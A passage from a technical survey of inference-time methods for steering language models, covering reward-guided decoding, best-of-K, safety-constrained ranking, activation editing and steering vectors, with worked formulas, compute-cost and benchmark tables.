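Its remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on pairs of partial answers, each given the label of the complete answer it came from. These labels can be wrong, since a preferred answer may begin badly. RAD also learns from unfinished texts, so it avoids the original problem, but it uses a different loss.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, had already given a precise definition of what a partial answer should score. Its value V is the average reward of the complete answers that the base model would go on to write. At each step, they look for the next-token distribution π that maximises

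λ · Σ π(v) · V(text so far, v) − Σ π(v) · log (π(v) / p(v))

The first sum is the expected value after the next token. The second is the KL divergence from the base model's distribution p, which penalises large changes. Setting the derivative to zero, under the condition that π sums to 1, makes log (π(v) / p(v)) equal to λ · V plus a constant, so

π(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(λ · V(text so far, v))

This is RAD's rule with a value in place of the reward. It is optimal for each next token, whereas reinforcement learning usually balances reward against divergence over whole answers.

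They learn V in two ways. The first, CD-FUDGE, trains the predictor on prefixes as FUDGE does, with the final reward as the label. The second, CD-Q, relies on the rule that the value of a text must equal the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the soup example, the weighted average of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.46, so CD-Q would train the value of "The soup was" towards 0.46. CD-Q can learn from existing answers, but training requires the base model's next-token probabilities.

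*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes to score a partial answer by its best possible completion instead of the average one. Training then makes the value of a text equal the highest value after any next token. If praise is rewarded, for example, "The soup was terrible" has a low average score because few continuations turn it into praise. Its best completion still scores high, because the text could go on to say that the chef replaced it with the best soup in town. Scoring by the best completion suits a decoder that reliably finds such endings. If the decoder still follows the base model's probabilities, the score will often be higher than the reward of the finished text.

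### Whole answers, safety limits and over-optimisation

The main alternative to token-by-token guidance is best-of-K, also called best-of-N, which generates several complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, as PPLM's ranking step did. This avoids the problem with prefixes because the reward model scores only finished text. Mudgal and colleagues also tested a compromise: the base model writes K short candidate blocks, the value predictor picks the best, and generation continues from there. This method reached the same reward as best-of-K with as few as a tenth of the candidates, and users could start reading after the first block.

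Best-of-K also limits how far the output can drift. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most

ln K − (K − 1) / K

For K = 16, best-of-K's divergence from the base model is at most 1.8. Mudgal and colleagues report clear signs of over-optimisation above a divergence of about 10, where a higher reward no longer means a better answer. Best-of-K needs at least about 60,000 candidates to reach that level, but token-level guidance can reach it with a large λ.

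Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, add an explicit safety limit. Alongside the reward r for helpfulness, a second model gives each answer a cost c for harmfulness, and the average cost must stay below a chosen budget. Their method, LARA, ranks answers by

r − λ · c

where λ works like a price for harm. If one answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 6, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, the first wins at λ = 0.3 and the second at λ = 0.6. The expected cost can only fall or stay the same as λ rises, so a simple search on a small set of prompts finds the lowest price that meets the budget. The theory applies to whole answers. For token-by-token methods, the resulting λ is only a reasonable guess.

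They tested LARA with best-of-N, ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, which they had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. Separate reward and cost models scored the answers to 1,024 test prompts. On Llama, all three token-level methods gave answers that were less harmful but also less helpful than the unguided model's. Best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among methods that do not change the model's weights, but Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under the same kind of constraint, did better.

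GPT-4o-mini, a second judge, gave broadly similar rankings and placed CD-Q first among the token-level methods. Chittepu and colleagues attribute its lead to the learned value function, which fits the criticism of reward models trained on complete answers, but they had to write their own version of CD-Q and didn't test this explanation separately. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-N also barely changed with λ. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models, so its ratings seem to reflect overall quality more than safety.

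### Gradients without a pass through the model

RE-Control, by Kong and colleagues, uses gradients as PPLM does but avoids the repeated passes through the base model. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) gives its formula for the next-token probabilities:

softmax(W · (z + u) + b)

Here z is the final hidden vector, W and b belong to the output layer, and u is the change. RE-Control uses a small network to estimate the value of z and adjusts u by following the gradient of this estimate. The gradient passes only through the small network. K-Steering works similarly but uses the gradient of a classifier instead of a value function.

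The formula expands to softmax((W · z + b) + W · u), so RE-Control adds W · u to the ordinary logits. It uses gradients to find u, as other gradient-based control methods do, but its effect is a form of weighted decoding. The final vector never enters the cache, so the change affects later tokens only through the choice of the current token, whereas PPLM's changes to the cache persist.

The value network needs a lot of training data. The original study used 349,000 prompts and had to store the model's hidden states for them. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps the same network and gradient updates but also trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so the network learns to separate them by a margin.

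Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, remove the gradient steps altogether. For each layer they train a linear probe, a vector of weights W that estimates the probability of the attribute from the layer's activation x as σ(W · x). If this estimate exceeds the permitted maximum p, LiSeCo adds

θ = [ln (p / (1 − p)) − W · x] / ‖W‖² · W

and otherwise it changes nothing. This is the smallest change that brings the estimate down to p. Take W = (3, 4) and x = (2, −1), so that W · x = 2 and the probe estimates a toxicity of 0.88. For p = 0.1 the target is ln (0.1 / 0.9) = −2.2, and the formula gives θ = −4.2 / 25 · (3, 4), or about (−0.50, −0.67). The new value of W · x is exactly −2.2.

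Steering vectors are simpler still. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, describe the common version, DiffMean, which computes one direction in advance:

v = average activation for texts with the attribute − average activation for texts without it

During generation, the method adds α · v at one layer for every token, whether or not the text needs it.

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they add. The table gives the estimated extra operations per token for a model with 8 billion parameters and vectors of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary forward pass through such a model takes about 16 billion operations per token. The estimate for RE-Control assumes ten gradient steps through the value network in *Pref-CTRL*, which has about 34 million weights.

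| Method | Extra operations per token | Share of a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM, ten updates | 480 billion | 3,000% |
| RE-Control, ten steps | 2 billion | 13% |
| LiSeCo, 24 layers | 0.4 million | 0.003% |
| Steering vector, one layer | A few thousand | Almost zero |

### What activation editing achieves

LiSeCo guarantees that the probe's estimate stays within the chosen range, but not that the text does. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested it on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, all without instruction tuning. Stricter limits steadily reduced toxic and negative text, but even the strictest did not eliminate it. LiSeCo reduced negativity more than prompting the instruction-tuned versions of the same models did, and its text was more natural. But the same classifier labelled the probes' training data and measured success, so the test could not reveal errors that the classifier and the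 probes shared.

The probes also depend on the text being similar to their training data, which consisted of sentences from news, travel guides and textbooks. The table shows the probability, according to a language classifier, that the output was Spanish when LiSeCo steered English prompts towards Spanish.

| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
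| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament debates | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Computer code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Gemma often switched to French or Portuguese instead. So the same probe design transferred well on two models and poorly on the third. Liu and Niehues had also seen this pattern with gradient guidance for translation.

These results don't show whether it is better to edit activations or logits. Cheng and Amo Alonso compared LiSeCo with prompting and two other activation methods. In their main results, An and colleagues compared SWAI with prompting and two other logit methods. Both papers include toxicity, but one measures how far it falls and the other measures how often the text has the requested label. They also use different models and classifiers.

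### When steering vectors fail

Fan and colleagues measured how often steering vectors succeed on three small instruction-tuned models. They combined 150 concepts, from "contains emojis" to "speaks as a caring peer", with 50 prompts and many control strengths, which gave 1.4 million answers. A steered answer counted as a success only if it showed the concept and answered the prompt coherently. GPT-5-nano labelled the answers, and its labels agreed well with human ones.

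| DiffMean | All concepts | Formatting and surface form | Kinds of statement | Topic and persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.7% | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.2% | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.1% | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

The averages include strengths that were far too low or too high, so a well-chosen strength would do better. They mainly reflect how narrow the useful range is. The concept doesn't appear when the strength is too low, and when it is too high, a request for emojis in an explanation of machine learning produces a row of emojis and no explanation, much like PPLM's repetition of "experiment". The useful range differs so much between concepts that no single strength suits them all.

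Fan and colleagues also found that they could often predict failure from the first six tokens. They compared the model's activations with and without steering over those tokens and trained a classifier to predict whether the steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. Its F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.8 for familiar concepts and 0.72 for new ones. A system could use such predictions to adjust the steering strength without generating every answer in full.

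Users would normally fix the strength once. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four methods this way in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They set each method to the strength that worked best on separate calibration data. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions about hallucination that the models answered as intended. CAA averages contrasts between examples, much like DiffMean. ITI uses linear directions found in the model's internal representations, and PCA uses the main direction of variation.

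| | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 58% | 52% | 72% |
| CAA | 84% | 58% | 56% | 88% |
| ITI | 88% | 70% | 52% | 78% |
| PCA | 28% | 50% | 50% | 72% |

The results depend as much on the model as on the method. CAA raised accuracy by 26 points on the smaller Llama and not at all on the larger one. PCA made the smaller Llama much worse. All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests that the test had about 50 questions, so a 4-point difference may be only two questions.

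Ding and colleagues then changed the prompts while keeping the steering strength fixed. When they added a misleading role description, CAA's control score on Llama 2 7B fell from 0.78 to 0.67. The unsteered model scored 0.59 on ordinary prompts. The same change made almost no difference on Qwen, where CAA had achieved little even before the change. CAA hardly affected the Llama models' scores on general tests of knowledge and reading, while PCA lowered them.

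### Access to the model

The choice of method also depends on what the provider of a model lets users see and change.

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Prompting, best-of-N | Text output |
| FUDGE, GeDi, DExperts, RAD, ARGS, Controlled Decoding, SWAI | Next-token probabilities and control over which token comes next |
| RE-Control | The final hidden vector and the output layer |
| LiSeCo, steering vectors | Activations inside the model, with the ability to change them |
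| PPLM | The cached keys and values, and gradients through the whole model |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has everything in the table. A commercial interface that returns only text allows only what is in the first row, and one that also returns some probabilities may allow parts of the second, as GPT-3's did for GeDi and DExperts.

*Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) shows that token-level guidance can work through text alone. A second language model judges each proposed word for social bias and fluency. If the word seems biased, the judge generates an explanation and the first model proposes another word. This raised the average fairness score by up to 0.40 on a 0-to-1 scale, although the same judge both guided the choices and scored the results.

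Most words can't carry a stereotype, so Raheem adds a preliminary question: could this word be biased here? If the answer is yes for a share φ of the words, and a full check takes Δ extra passes, the average number of passes per word is

2 + φ · Δ

GPT-4o-mini answered yes to the preliminary question for 13% of words, so if the check takes three extra passes, the average is 2.4 passes per word. Gemma 3 4B answered yes for 95% of words, which raises the average to 4.9. This is more than the 4 passes per word needed to check every word without asking the question.
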